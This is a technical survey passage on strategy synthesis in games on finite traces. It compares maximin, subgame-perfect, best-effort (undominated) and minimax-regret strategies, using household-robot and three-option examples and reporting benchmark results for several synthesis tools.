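In the household game the thresholds are 0.3, 0.7 and 1. If the cat starts in the bedroom, the robot can force only 0.3, so it follows that threshold and vacuums the living room. If the cat then moves into the living room, the bedroom is free and the robot can force 1, so it switches to that threshold and vacuums the bedroom. An ordinary maximin strategy could have ended the play at that moment with 0.3.

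The agent switches strategies only finitely often, so it cannot keep starting new plans without ever finishing one. The threshold never falls during a play, because the reply for threshold b leads into the winning region for b, where some reply keeps b winnable in the next round. The formula has only finitely many values, so the threshold can rise only finitely often. After its last rise, the agent follows a single winning strategy, which brings the play closer to its target in every round.

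By Theorem 11 of Camacho and colleagues' paper, the construction takes at most doubly exponential time, like the search for an ordinary maximin strategy. This may seem surprising, since the parallel run needs a state for every combination of states of the separate automata. But a formula of length k has at most 2^k values. If each automaton has at most 2^(2^(ck)) states for some constant c, the number of combinations is at most

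(2^(2^(ck)))^(2^k) = 2^(2^(ck) · 2^k) = 2^(2^((c+1)k)),

which is still doubly exponential in k.

The strategy constructed in the proof of Theorem 11 is reliably context-aware only while the environment keeps to the assumptions. Once the environment breaks one, the agent may let the play go on forever, and such a play counts as won in the threshold games at every threshold, including 1. For example, if the vacuum fails to clean the living room, contrary to the rules of the game, the strategy may let the robot run forever without cleaning the bedroom. Under the definition, however, a continuation that never produces a finished trace has value 0, so a robot that could still clean the bedroom would have to do it. The proof does not address this case.

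### Subgame perfection

Game theorists use a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame-perfect strategy is optimal after every history that the rules allow, including histories that the strategy would never reach. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021), in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, want this property because a strategy that is optimal only at the start may fail to exploit an opponent's poor play. Camacho and colleagues give the same reason for their requirement.

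The context-aware rule already covers poor play by the environment, because a strategy has to allow for every move the environment can make. Subgame perfection adds the histories in which the agent has departed from its own strategy. In the three-option game, the strategy "play A, but keep 3 after B and a lenient reply" is context-aware, because an agent that follows it never plays B. It is not subgame perfect, because taking 6 is better after B and a lenient reply.

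The difference affects play only when the agent can fail to carry out its strategy. For example, a robot that means to take the left corridor but rolls into the right one needs sensible instructions for the right one. Selten modelled such mistakes in 1975 as a trembling hand that occasionally picks the wrong move. In games on finite traces, a designer can add these instructions to any context-aware strategy, without altering the rest of it, by filling in an optimal continuation after each history that the strategy excludes.

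### Where such strategies exist

Context-aware and subgame-perfect strategies always exist when the players alternate, the play is finite and the goal has finitely many values. Other games need further conditions to guarantee that such strategies exist.

Bouyer and colleagues studied games in which players take turns moving around a finite graph, possibly with chance moves, and play never ends. Optimal play may require the players to remember something about the past. For instance, if the goal is for the greatest number seen during the play to be even, players need only remember the greatest number so far, however large the graph is. Bouyer and colleagues proved that if one memory that depends on the goal but not on the graph is enough for optimal play, it is also enough for subgame-perfect play. A goal automaton is a memory of this kind. The result does not extend to goals that require a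 finite memory that grows with the size of the graph.

**Simultaneous moves.** When both players choose at once and the agent maximizes its probability of winning, even an optimal strategy may not exist. In a well-known example, the hide-or-run game, a runner hiding behind a wall wants to get home, and an opponent has one snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, and the opponent throws or waits. The runner loses if it runs while the opponent throws. It wins if it runs while the opponent waits, or if the opponent throws while it hides. A runner that runs with a small probability p > 0 in each round wins with probability at least 1 − p. No strategy guarantees a win with probability 1, because the opponent can wait forever if the runner never runs, and can otherwise throw in the first round in which the runner might run.

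Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2023), in *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives*, describe a game in which an optimal strategy exists but no strategy is optimal after every history. The player wins if the play visits certain bad states only finitely often, and the best achievable probability of winning is 1/2. Their optimal strategy switches plans after a visit to a bad state and then wins with a probability slightly below 1/2. After any single visit, the player could start afresh with a strategy that achieves the full 1/2, but a player who does this after every visit may go on visiting bad states forever. Camacho and colleagues avoid this danger by using a threshold that rises only finitely often.

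For goals that depend only on how the play continues in the long run, Bordais and colleagues also prove that a strategy that is optimal after every history exists if some optimal strategy uses only finitely many ways of randomizing. In the game with the bad states, the optimal strategy has to use ever smaller probabilities, so the theorem does not apply.

The guaranteed value of a finite trace avoids these difficulties because it is the worst single outcome, not a probability. An agent that cannot see the environment's simultaneous move can guarantee exactly what it could by moving first.

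**Infinite play.** With infinitely many possible values, there may be no best guarantee, even without simultaneous moves. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/n by stopping in round n and 0 by never stopping. It can get as close to 1 as it likes, but stopping one round later would always have earned more. The usual remedy is to accept a small shortfall, because strategies that are almost optimal after every history can exist where exactly optimal ones do not. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, construct strategies that keep a player's expected payoff within δ of the maximin value after every history, for any chosen δ > 0. Their construction allows simultaneous moves and applies to games with finitely many states and actions and bounded payoffs that depend only on the long run, such as long-term averages.

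**Incomplete preferences.** All the comparisons so far require that any two plays can be ranked. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement. An automaton reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. The resulting preferences may be cyclic or leave some plays unranked. The value of a game is then the set of plays that the player can be sure of improving on, rather than a number.

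Suppose the robot's battery lasts for one room and the designer refuses to rank the living room against the bedroom. One strategy guarantees a result at least as good as any play that cleans only the living room. Another does the same for the bedroom. No single strategy guarantees both, so none is optimal. Because an optimal strategy may not exist, Bruyère and colleagues work out how hard it is to decide whether a given game has one. A designer who assigns weights such as 0.3 and 0.7 avoids the problem but has to choose the weights.

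### Several goals that cannot all be met

Synthesis tools traditionally report failure when an agent cannot guarantee every part of its specification. Cao and colleagues treat such a specification as a set of weighted LTLf goals and define three standards for doing as well as possible.

- Max-guarantee synthesis counts a goal only if the strategy meets it in every play. The value of a strategy is the total weight of those goals.
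- Max-observation synthesis adds up the weights of the goals that each play meets, and takes the lowest total over all plays. Different plays may meet different goals.
- Incremental max-observation synthesis requires the highest such total after every history that the strategy can reach.

Max-observation is ordinary maximin with a weighted sum as the value, and its incremental version is the context-aware rule. With equal weights, the max-observation value is never lower than the max-guarantee value, because every goal that a strategy meets in all plays counts toward the total of each play.

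The three standards give different results for the five-room robot from the first section. Under max-guarantee it goes to Room 1, and under max-observation it goes to the switch. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and finds that it can either continue to Room 3, for two rooms in total, or go down to Rooms 4 and 5, for three. Max-observation permits both routes. The environment could have set the switch the other way and held the robot to two rooms, so the guarantee at the start is 2 whichever route the robot takes here. The incremental standard requires the route through Rooms 4 and 5.

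A designer can also require the agent to promise certain goals while maximizing the total over all the goals. If the robot must visit the room where a patient is waiting for medicine, the designer removes every state in which that goal is unmet from the targets, then maximizes the total as before. Cao and colleagues also allow a goal to have one weight if the agent promises it and another if the agent merely happens to meet it, since some goals are worth little without a promise.

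#### An algorithm that handles each state once

Cao and colleagues first build an automaton for each goal and combine them into one product automaton, whose states record the progress on every goal. All their games use this product, and only the target states differ. Let v₁ > v₂ > … be the possible totals and let Fₖ be the set of states in which the met goals add up to exactly vₖ. Starting with W₀ = ∅, the algorithm computes

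Wₖ = the states from which the agent can force the play into Wₖ₋₁ ∪ Fₖ.

Wₖ contains the states from which the agent can force a total of at least vₖ. The agent can force a higher total from the states in Wₖ₋₁, and the algorithm reuses these states as targets so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A state that first appears in Wₖ gets the label vₖ and a move that leads towards the target.

In the household game, "both clean" gets the label 1, "only the bedroom clean" gets 0.7, and the other two states get 0.3. If no room is clean and the cat goes to the living room, the robot's best move is to vacuum the bedroom, which leads to a state with label 0.7.

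The running time is linear in the size of the product automaton because each state enters the computation at most twice, once as a target and once as a state from which the agent can force a target. Solving a new game for every total could take up to 2^n times as long for n goals. For plain max-observation, a binary search over the totals reduces this factor to about n. Binary search does not work for the incremental version because labeling the states requires the layers that the search would skip. The running time is not linear in the length of the goals. Cao and colleagues prove that max-guarantee and max-observation synthesis are, like ordinary LTLf synthesis, complete for doubly exponential time.

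The algorithm labels every state of the product, including those the robot would enter only by mistake. The resulting strategy therefore remains optimal after a mistake, as subgame perfection requires.

#### Tests on 1,145 specifications

Cao and colleagues tested their methods on 1,145 specifications from the SYNTCOMP competition. Each specification is a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas, which they treated as separate goals. No agent can guarantee all the goals in any one specification. They ran each method on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds per specification.

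| Method | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | 1,060 |
| Max-observation | 1,005 |
| Incremental, by solving a game for every total | 1,006 |
| Incremental, by the linear-time algorithm | 1,008 |

These counts measure speed. Computing a strategy with the best guarantee after every history takes almost no more time than computing one with the best guarantee only at the start. The linear-time algorithm helped less in practice than its theoretical bound suggests. It solved two more specifications than the simpler incremental method, which was sometimes faster. The linear-time algorithm needs fewer steps, but each step works with larger sets of states, and the tool's compact encoding of those sets becomes slow as they grow more complicated.

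Max-guarantee solved the most specifications because it can often work with a few goals at a time, which keeps the automaton small. Max-observation always needs the full product, and its targets can be unwieldy. For example, there are 4,845 ways to choose 16 of 20 goals, and the target for meeting 16 has to include all of them.

Only one reported result measures value. On 16 specifications, max-observation guaranteed a strictly higher total than max-guarantee. The number of specifications that both methods solved is between 920 and 1,005, so the improvement appeared in less than 2 percent of the cases where a comparison was possible. On the rest, committing to particular goals in advance did as well in the worst case as leaving them open. The competition's specifications may understate the benefit, because each was written as a single requirement rather than a list of goals to trade against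 each other. Situations like the robot's switch, where the environment decides which of two equally good sets of goals is available, may be more common in practice than in these files.

The tests do not measure how much the incremental strategy improves on the ordinary one. Cao and colleagues conclude that strictly better guarantees are available in practice with little extra computation. Their measurements support the claim about computation, but they do not report how many specifications have a history after which the incremental strategy guarantees more than the ordinary one, or how much more. The two strategies have the same guarantee at the start by definition, so a comparison would have to look at later histories or run the strategies against environments that are not always hostile.

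### The three-option game

The context-aware rule excludes B-keep because, after B and a lenient reply, B-keep guarantees 3 and B-take guarantees 6. It also excludes C at the start, as ordinary maximin does, leaving A and B-take.

| Strategy | Guarantee at the start | Guarantee after B and a lenient reply | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | never gets there | yes |
| B-keep | 3 | 3 | no |
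| B-take | 3 | 6 | yes |
| C | 1 | never gets there | no |

The rule cannot separate the remaining two strategies, A and B-take. It compares strategies only after histories that both can reach, and the only such history here is the start, where both guarantee 3. B-take can do better than A only after a lenient reply to B, which A never reaches. Subgame perfection does not separate them either. It requires a strategy that starts with A to include the instruction to take 6 after B and a lenient reply, but it still allows the agent to start with A.

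The household robot can avoid opportunities in the same way. Suppose it has cleaned the living room and the cat is still in the bedroom. It can end the play now with 0.3, or wait five more rounds in case the cat moves and then end the play. Waiting doesn't lower the payoff in this game, and if the cat moves, the robot gets 1. But both strategies guarantee 0.3, so both are context-aware. Camacho and colleagues' construction ends the play at once, because among the replies that secure the current threshold it always chooses one that finishes soonest.

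The consequences are worse in the earlier game where the environment decides when the vacuum fails, because no strategy guarantees more than 0 until the vacuum has worked at least once. A robot that never switches the vacuum on never reaches a history with a higher guarantee, so it counts as context-aware. The rule does solve the problem of the dead battery, since the robot learns whether the battery is charged at the start, whatever it does, and must use it if so. The rule doesn't help with the vacuum because the robot finds out whether the vacuum works only by trying it.

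A rule can rank B-take above A only if it uses outcomes above the minimum. For example, dominance rules out A because B-take is never worse and sometimes better.

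## Undominated and best-effort strategies

One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every environment strategy and better against at least one. Write value(σ, τ) for the value of the play that an agent strategy σ and an environment strategy τ produce together. Then σ′ dominates σ if

value(σ′, τ) ≥ value(σ, τ) for every τ, and value(σ′, τ) > value(σ, τ) for some τ.

A strategy is undominated, or admissible, if no other strategy dominates it.

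An environment strategy specifies a reply to every history. In the three-option game, it must specify a reply to B and a reply to C, so there are four environment strategies.

| Agent | Hostile after B and C | Hostile after B, lenient after C | Lenient after B, hostile after C | Lenient after B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B-keep | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B-take | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
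| C | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

B-take does as well as A and B-keep in the first two columns and better in the last two, so it dominates both. No strategy dominates B-take. C guarantees only 1, but it is also undominated because it is the only strategy that can get 10.

A designer should avoid dominated strategies because replacing one with a strategy that dominates it can't lead to a worse result, whatever the environment turns out to be. This argument doesn't require probabilities or assume that the environment is hostile. The replacement also can't lower the guaranteed value, because a strategy that does at least as well against every environment has a worst outcome that is at least as good.

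The argument assumes that the environment responds to the agent's moves and not to its program. A customer who read the program might pay B-keep a bonus for declining the 6, and the table has no column for such a customer. The assumption holds in games on traces because the environment sees only moves.

### Positions from which no one can force a win

Game theorists have long used dominance to compare the rows of a payoff table. In 2007, Berwanger extended it to infinite games on graphs, in which players take turns moving a token, see every move, and either win or lose. According to *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information* (Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues, 2017), he proved that every player in such a game has an undominated strategy, and that every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. Without the second result, a designer might keep replacing one strategy with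 a better one and never reach an undominated strategy.

Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, asked how a player should act in a position from which it cannot force a win. The standard theory treats all strategies as equally good there. Faella objected that the opponent often represents something that isn't hostile, such as the applications an operating system schedules. Even a hostile opponent may have fewer moves in reality than in the model. Either way, a player that keeps trying may win.

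Faella compared dominance with several other criteria for goals that a play either meets or misses:

- A winning strategy forces a win from every starting position where some strategy can.
- A strongly winning strategy forces a win after every history that it can reach and from which some strategy can force one.
- A subgame-perfect strategy does this after all histories.
- Three cooperative criteria replace "forces a win" with "can win if the opponent helps".
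- An optimal strategy has the highest probability of winning against an opponent that chooses among its moves at random, with equal probabilities.

When the only values are 0 and 1, "strongly winning" means the same as "context-aware maximin". Faella saw no need for the stronger condition of subgame perfection, because the extra histories it covers never arise when a program follows its strategy. Subgame perfection can also require more memory.

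But a strongly winning strategy may let the player give up too easily. In one of Faella's examples, a player wins by visiting a certain position infinitely often. After each visit, the player can either quit or pass the move to the opponent, who may send the token back or end the player's chances. The player can never force a win, so quitting at once is strongly winning. The random-opponent criterion doesn't exclude quitting either. A random opponent will eventually fail to send the token back, so every strategy wins with probability 0. Dominance does exclude quitting, because always passing the move wins against an opponent who always sends the token back.

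Optimality against a random opponent has a worse fault. Suppose the player can move straight to its target or take a route on which the opponent can delay it forever. A random opponent delays it only for a while, so both routes win with probability 1 and both are optimal. Against a hostile opponent, the second route loses a game that the player could have won. Faella therefore rejected this criterion and settled on undominated strategies, which pass every test in the comparison and assume nothing about how the opponent behaves. (Faella added that some applications might use the random opponent as a second criterion, for histories from which no strategy can force a win.)

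Faella also proved that a strategy is undominated if and only if it is strongly winning and cooperatively strongly winning. That is, after every history it can reach, the strategy forces a win if any strategy can, and otherwise keeps a chance of winning if any strategy can.

One half of the proof shows that a strategy σ that fails either requirement is dominated. Suppose σ might lose after some history h from which another continuation would force a win. Switching to that continuation after h turns some losses into wins and never turns a win into a loss. The same is true if σ is certain to lose after h while another continuation might win, because σ has no wins after h that switching could turn into losses.

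For the other half, suppose σ meets both requirements but another strategy σ′ wins against some opponent strategy τ that defeats σ. The two plays agree up to a history h, where the agent's moves first differ.

1. Since σ loses to τ, it does not force a win from h. As σ is strongly winning, no strategy can force one, so after the rival's move the opponent can still defeat σ′.
2. Since σ′ wins against τ, a win from h is possible. As σ is cooperatively strongly winning, the opponent can help σ to win after its own move.
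3. The two moves lead to separate branches of the game, so a single opponent can do both. It plays like τ up to h, then defeats σ′ on one branch and helps σ on the other.

Against this third opponent σ wins and σ′ loses, so σ′ does not dominate σ.

Undominated play can require the player to remember how it reached a position. Suppose the goal is to visit marked positions twice, and the player comes to a fork. The first branch always leads to one marked position. The second leads to two if the opponent helps, and otherwise to none. A player that has already visited one marked position should take the first branch, but a player that has visited none must take the second. This is no problem in games on finite traces, because the automaton for the goal already records the relevant history.

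### Best-effort synthesis

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) proposed that when no strategy can guarantee a goal, tools should return an undominated strategy instead of reporting failure. The paper calls this a best-effort strategy and gives algorithms for both infinite traces and LTLf.

Their test assigns a value to each history h at which the agent has to move. For a strategy σ that can reach h, val(σ, h) is

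- +1 (win) if σ meets the goal in every play that continues from h;
- −1 (lose) if σ meets it in none of them;
- 0 (pending) if σ meets it in some but not all.

Let val(h) be the highest value of val(σ, h) over all strategies σ that can reach h. A strategy σ is best-effort exactly when val(σ, h) = val(h) for every history h that it can reach. This equation combines the two requirements in Faella's theorem.

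The unreliable vacuum from the previous section gives a game with two branches.

| Robot | Vacuum works | Vacuum fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switches it on | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves it off | 0 | 0 |

As before, both strategies are context-aware maximin strategies. But at the start, switching it on has the value "pending" and leaving it off has the value "lose", so only switching it on is best-effort.

For goals that are simply met or missed, every best-effort strategy is a context-aware maximin strategy. If some strategy can force a win after a history, the test requires the agent to force one. If none can, every guarantee is 0 and the maximin rule requires nothing. With more than two values this can fail, as the survival of C shows, because raising a guarantee from 1 to 3 may mean giving up a possible 10, whereas raising it from 0 to 1 gives up nothing when 1 is the highest possible value.

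If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, because a winning strategy dominates any strategy that ever misses the goal. A designer can therefore ask for a best-effort strategy without first checking whether the goal is achievable. Aminof and colleagues prove that a best-effort strategy always exists and that finding one is complete for doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis. Translating the problem into a general logic of strategies would have given a bound with four nested exponentials.

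### The algorithm

Without assumptions about the environment, the method has four steps.

1. Build the deterministic automaton for the goal.
2. Solve the ordinary reachability game. This gives the winning region W and a winning strategy for it.
3. Solve the same game again with a helpful environment. The computation is the same, except that it adds a state if the agent has a move after which some environment move, rather than every one, leads into the set. This gives the cooperative region, together with a strategy that can reach the goal with help.
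4. Combine the two strategies. In W, follow the winning strategy. In the rest of the cooperative region, follow the cooperative one. Anywhere else the goal is out of reach and any move will do.

In the household game, suppose the robot's goal is to clean both rooms. A position records which rooms are clean and where the cat is when the robot has to act. W contains the positions where both rooms are clean, and those where only one room is dirty and the cat is in the other. From every other position the robot can succeed, but only with the cat's help.

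Under the combined strategy, the robot therefore vacuums the room without the cat if no room is clean. If the cat is in the only dirty room, the robot waits. When the cat leaves, the position enters W and the robot vacuums that room.

The strategy depends only on the current position, so it requires no assumptions about what the cat is trying to do. It also handles an environment that alternates between helping and obstructing. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a human moves the blocks. The human helps, the robot then idles for a round, and the human removes a block. The robot puts it back, the human helps again, and the robot finishes the arch.

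A strategy can include an idle round and still pass the test, because at a pending history it only has to keep a chance of success. It doesn't need the best chance or the quickest route. A robot that idled forever would fail, because it would never succeed against any human.

### Tools and running times

The second game adds little to the running time. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, also from 2023, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu test their tool BeSyft on a counting game. In each round the environment may request an increment to a binary counter, and the agent grants or ignores the request. The agent's goal is to set every bit to 1. The environment must at some point make at least K requests in a row, which may or may not be enough for the agent to reach its goal. The benchmark has 100 instances, with up to 10 bits and K up to 10.

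In a comparison of three versions of the tool, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance, none solved an instance with more than 8 bits. At 8 bits, two versions timed out once K reached 8, while the third solved all ten instances and was often faster by orders of magnitude. The third version builds one automaton for the assumption and one for the goal, then uses their product for every game and changes only the target states. The slower versions spend time building or shrinking additional automata.

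Building the automata took most of the fastest version's time, and the cooperative game took less than 10 percent. On some instances this version was even faster than a tool for ordinary synthesis, which built and minimized one large automaton for the whole problem.

For planning, De Giacomo and colleagues wrote a second tool, BeSyftP, which works directly on the description of the robot's actions and their possible effects instead of translating it into an LTLf formula. The task was to place objects in a line of locations while a human interfered. With one object, the translation method could handle at most 6 locations within 1,200 seconds, and BeSyftP handled 1,000 locations. More objects make the goal longer, and with six objects BeSyftP handled only 10 locations. BeSyftP took 10 to 15 percent longer than a program that solved only the cooperative game.

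These absolute limits are now mostly of historical interest. In 2025, the tool by Li and colleagues outperformed four leading synthesis programs on 3,380 instances, although it looks for winning strategies, not best-effort ones. The finding that solving the cooperative game takes little extra computation should last longer, since it concerns the added work rather than the speed of a particular tool, but it comes from two families of benchmarks, both designed by the people who built the tools.

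### When waiting always looks better

Aminof and colleagues' existence result depends on how they define a strategy. They let the agent wait forever and count an endless play as a missed goal. Camacho and colleagues instead require every strategy to end the play eventually.

In the earlier example, the robot has cleaned the living room while the cat sits in the bedroom. Waiting six rounds before giving up dominates waiting five, because it gives the same result if the cat leaves within five rounds and a better one if the cat leaves in the sixth. Waiting seven dominates waiting six for the same reason, and so on. If every strategy must end, each one is dominated by one that waits a round longer, so no undominated strategy exists.

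If endless waiting is allowed, it is the best-effort strategy for the goal of cleaning both rooms. It is a poor choice for the graded goal, where the robot already has 0.3, because if the cat stays in the bedroom forever, the play never finishes and is worth 0. Endless waiting is therefore undominated but guarantees only 0, while stopping guarantees 0.3. Every strategy that guarantees 0.3 is dominated, so no strategy here is both maximin and undominated.

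Brenguier and colleagues note that undominated strategies may not exist when payoffs are graded, and construct a similar chain for games with hidden moves. In one of their games, a player can press a button once and wins only if the opponent has already pressed a hidden button. Waiting one more round before pressing is always better, but a player who waits forever never wins.

A deadline solves the problem in the household. If the robot's battery lasts for 100 rounds, the robot has only finitely many strategies to compare, and it can wait until the last round in which it can still end the play. The older convention, under which the agent gets credit for any initial part of the play, also solves the problem, because the robot then keeps its 0.3 while it waits.

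For graded goals, designers can also combine the guarantee with the cooperative test. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) arranges goals in tiers, each harder than the last. After every history, its adaptive strategy guarantees the highest tier it can. Among the moves that keep this guarantee, it chooses one that leaves the highest further tier achievable if the environment cooperates.

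In one example, a robot must clean an office, should preferably also clean a laboratory, and ideally should clean the laboratory first. The building manager can close the laboratory gates and trap the robot inside. An adaptive robot therefore gives up the ideal order, cleans the office first, and then goes to the laboratory if the gates are open. A best-effort strategy for the office alone could stop after the office. A best-effort strategy for the single goal of cleaning both rooms could enter the laboratory first and get trapped there.

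In the three-option game, let the tiers be "at least 3", "at least 6" and "10". The agent can guarantee the first tier, so the adaptive rule excludes C. Of the strategies that guarantee this tier, only B-take leaves the second tier possible, so the rule selects B-take. The method takes time quadratic in the number of tiers. If a higher tier can remain possible forever, as in the cat example, the designer still has to set a deadline or credit the agent with what it has already achieved.

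### Absurd opponents

A strategy does not dominate another if it does worse against even one implausible environment strategy, even if it does better against many plausible ones. The proof of Faella's theorem relies on such an implausible environment strategy, which helps the agent after one move and defeats it after the other, and is constructed only to make the two agent strategies incomparable.

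Suppose the designer of the household game forgets to specify the effects of vacuuming. The game then permits an environment in which the bedroom becomes clean if the robot stands still in the first round and stays dirty otherwise, so no strategy that starts by vacuuming dominates one that starts by standing still. A best-effort strategy can therefore start by standing still.

Aminof and colleagues address this by letting the designer state an assumption about the environment, such as "a room becomes clean when, and only when, the robot vacuums it". The agent's strategies are then compared only against environment strategies that satisfy the assumption however the agent moves. At least one such environment strategy must exist, or there would be nothing to compare against. The magical environment violates the assumption, so it can no longer prevent one agent strategy from dominating another.

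For winning strategies, a designer can put the assumption into the goal, changing it to "if the assumption holds, then the goal is met", and solve an ordinary synthesis problem. Aminof and colleagues use a *Star Wars* example to show that this fails for best-effort strategies. The droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a ship and wants to avoid being dismantled before someone rescues it. Under the port's rules, its captors dismantle it if it ever stops loading while boxes remain, or if the ship has to leave before the loading is finished. If C-3PO sees Luke Skywalker, it is rescued two steps later.

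Under the port's rules, a best-effort droid keeps loading, since stopping means certain destruction unless it has finished, the ship is leaving or Luke has appeared. If the rules are instead made part of the goal, the droid also succeeds whenever the port breaks them. Suppose a port starts with 40 kilograms of boxes, 10 more than the droid can load in one step. If the droid loads nothing, this port breaks its rules by doing nothing, so the droid succeeds. If the droid starts loading, the port declares that the ship must leave and dismantles the droid, as the rules allow. Against this port, idling succeeds and loading fails, so no strategy that loads in the first step dominates one that does not. The modified goal therefore allows a best-effort strategy that gets the droid dismantled in every port that follows the rules.

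To avoid this, the full algorithm solves three games on the same automaton. The first is the adversarial game for "if the assumption holds, then the goal is met". The second finds the states from which the environment can still satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. The third is the cooperative game, in which the environment may help only with moves that stay within those states, so the agent never relies on help that would break the assumption.

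Another way to exclude strange opponents is to assume that the environment has its own goals. In an earlier variant of the three-option game, the environment gets 5 for a lenient reply to C and nothing for a hostile one, so replying leniently to C dominates being hostile for the environment. Once the two columns with a hostile reply to C are deleted, C yields 10 in both remaining columns and dominates every other option. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination. *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas, 2013) determines how hard it is to answer questions about the surviving strategies in a large class of infinite games. The method requires reliable knowledge of the environment's goals. If the designer is wrong about the 5, the agent may end with 1.

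Both remedies either allow an environment strategy or exclude it, and neither can give one strategy less weight than another. Suppose the robot has two vacuums and enough charge to try only one. The first works 999 times in 1,000 and the second once in 1,000. The designer cannot truthfully assume that the first never fails or that the second never works. The permitted environments therefore include one in which the first fails and the second works, so choosing the second is still a best-effort strategy.

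## Measuring a strategy against what was achievable

In the three-option game, 3 is the best available result against an environment that is hostile throughout, but a poor one if the environment would have let option C end with 10. Maximin does not account for this difference. A designer can do so by comparing a strategy's result with the best that any strategy could have got against the same environment.

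*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, it may be impossible to guarantee every deadline for that many planes, so a system built only to keep its guarantee could stop serving planes altogether. But the available resources may still be enough for these particular 101 planes, in which case a good system would serve them all.

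### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage turned the comparison into a decision rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's work on maximin. The regret of an agent strategy σ against an environment strategy τ is

regret(σ, τ) = (the maximum of value(σ′, τ) over all agent strategies σ′) − value(σ, τ).

The regret of σ is its largest regret over all τ. Minimax regret picks a strategy for which this number is lowest.

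In the three-option game, the best available results against the four environment strategies are 3, 10, 6 and 10. Subtracting a strategy's own results from these gives its regrets.

| Agent | Hostile after B and C | Hostile after B, lenient after C | Lenient after B, hostile after C | Lenient after B and C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| B-keep | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
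| B-take | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret selects C, which maximin rejects. C can end with 1, but no other strategy would then have brought more than 6, so its regret is at most 5. Each of the other strategies may end with 3 when C would have brought 10, a regret of at least 7.

The table assumes that the environment's replies to B and C are independent. If the environment instead chooses one reply before play and gives it to either option, only the first and last columns remain. The largest regrets are then 7 for A, 7 for B-keep, 4 for B-take and 2 for C. The rule still chooses C, but it now ranks B-take above A and B-keep. In the full table those three tie, even though B-take dominates the other two. Replacing a strategy with one that dominates it never raises the regret, so a designer can safely use dominance to break such ties.

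Minimax regret requires more exact values than maximin because it subtracts them. Suppose that ending with 1, 3 and 10 has utilities 0, 9 and 10, as in the earlier reply to Harsanyi. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, but A's largest regret is now only 1 and C's is at least 9, so minimax regret no longer chooses C.

### Computing regret

Backward induction does not work directly on regret, because the regret of ending with a value of 3 depends on what the agent passed up earlier. *Iterated Regret Minimization in Game Graphs* (Filiot, Le Gall and Raskin, 2010) solves this by carrying a record of what was passed up forward through the game. Its players minimize costs, but the method works the same way for values.

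1. For every position, compute the cooperative value, which is the highest value reachable if the environment helps.
2. During play, keep a record of the highest cooperative value among the moves that the agent could have made and did not.
3. When the play ends, charge the agent the difference between this record and its result, or nothing if the result is at least as high.
4. Find the strategy whose worst-case charge is lowest, as in an ordinary maximin game.

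The cooperative value is the right benchmark because an environment can cooperate on every branch the agent avoids without changing the actual play. In the three-option game, an agent that chooses C passes up A, with a cooperative value of 3, and B, with 6. Its record is the higher of these, 6, so it falls short by 5 if it ends with 1 and has no shortfall if it ends with 10. An agent that chooses A or B passes up C, with a cooperative value of 10, and falls short by 7 if it ends with 3.

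If the payoff depends only on where the play ends, the computation takes polynomial time in the size of the game graph. The record has only as many possible values as there are final payoffs. For a graded goal of length k, keeping the record therefore multiplies the number of automaton states by at most about 2^k, and the total time remains doubly exponential.

Minimax regret gives little guidance in the household game. Whatever strategy the robot follows, the cat may stay in the bedroom until the robot ends the play, even though it might have left one round later if the robot had waited. The robot then gets at most 0.3 when it could have achieved 1, so every strategy has a regret of at least 0.7. Vacuuming the room without the cat and then quitting has a regret of exactly 0.7, so it is optimal under this rule.

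### What the opponent is allowed to do

The benchmark also depends on which environment strategies the designer considers possible. *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) illustrates this with an endless game in which the agent's payoff is its long-run average reward per step. From the starting position, the agent goes left or right, and the environment either sends it back or lets it through. On the left, the agent averages 0 if it is sent back every time and receives 2 per step forever once it is let through. On the right, the corresponding payoffs are 1/2 and 1.

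If the opponent can use any strategy, the agent should always go left. It may get 0 when going right would have given 1, so its regret is 1. Always going right risks getting 1/2 when going left would have given 2, so its regret is 3/2.

Now suppose the opponent makes the same choice on every visit to a position. The agent can go left once and, if the opponent sends it back, go right from then on. A single failed attempt does not affect a long-run average, so the regret is 0.

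Finally, suppose the opponent fixes its sequence of moves in advance, without regard to where the agent is. Always going left is again best. It earns 2 if the sequence ever lets the agent through. Otherwise it earns 0, whereas going right would have earned 1/2, so its regret is 1/2.

The restrictions that lower regret also make it harder to compute. The table shows how hard it is, for two kinds of payoff, to decide whether some strategy keeps regret below a chosen limit.

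| Opponent's strategies | Lowest regret in the example | Payoff is the highest value seen | Payoff is the long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | polynomial time | as hard as the ordinary maximin problem |
| Same choice on every visit | 0 | polynomial space | polynomial space |
| Sequence fixed in advance | 1/2 | exponential time | no algorithm exists |

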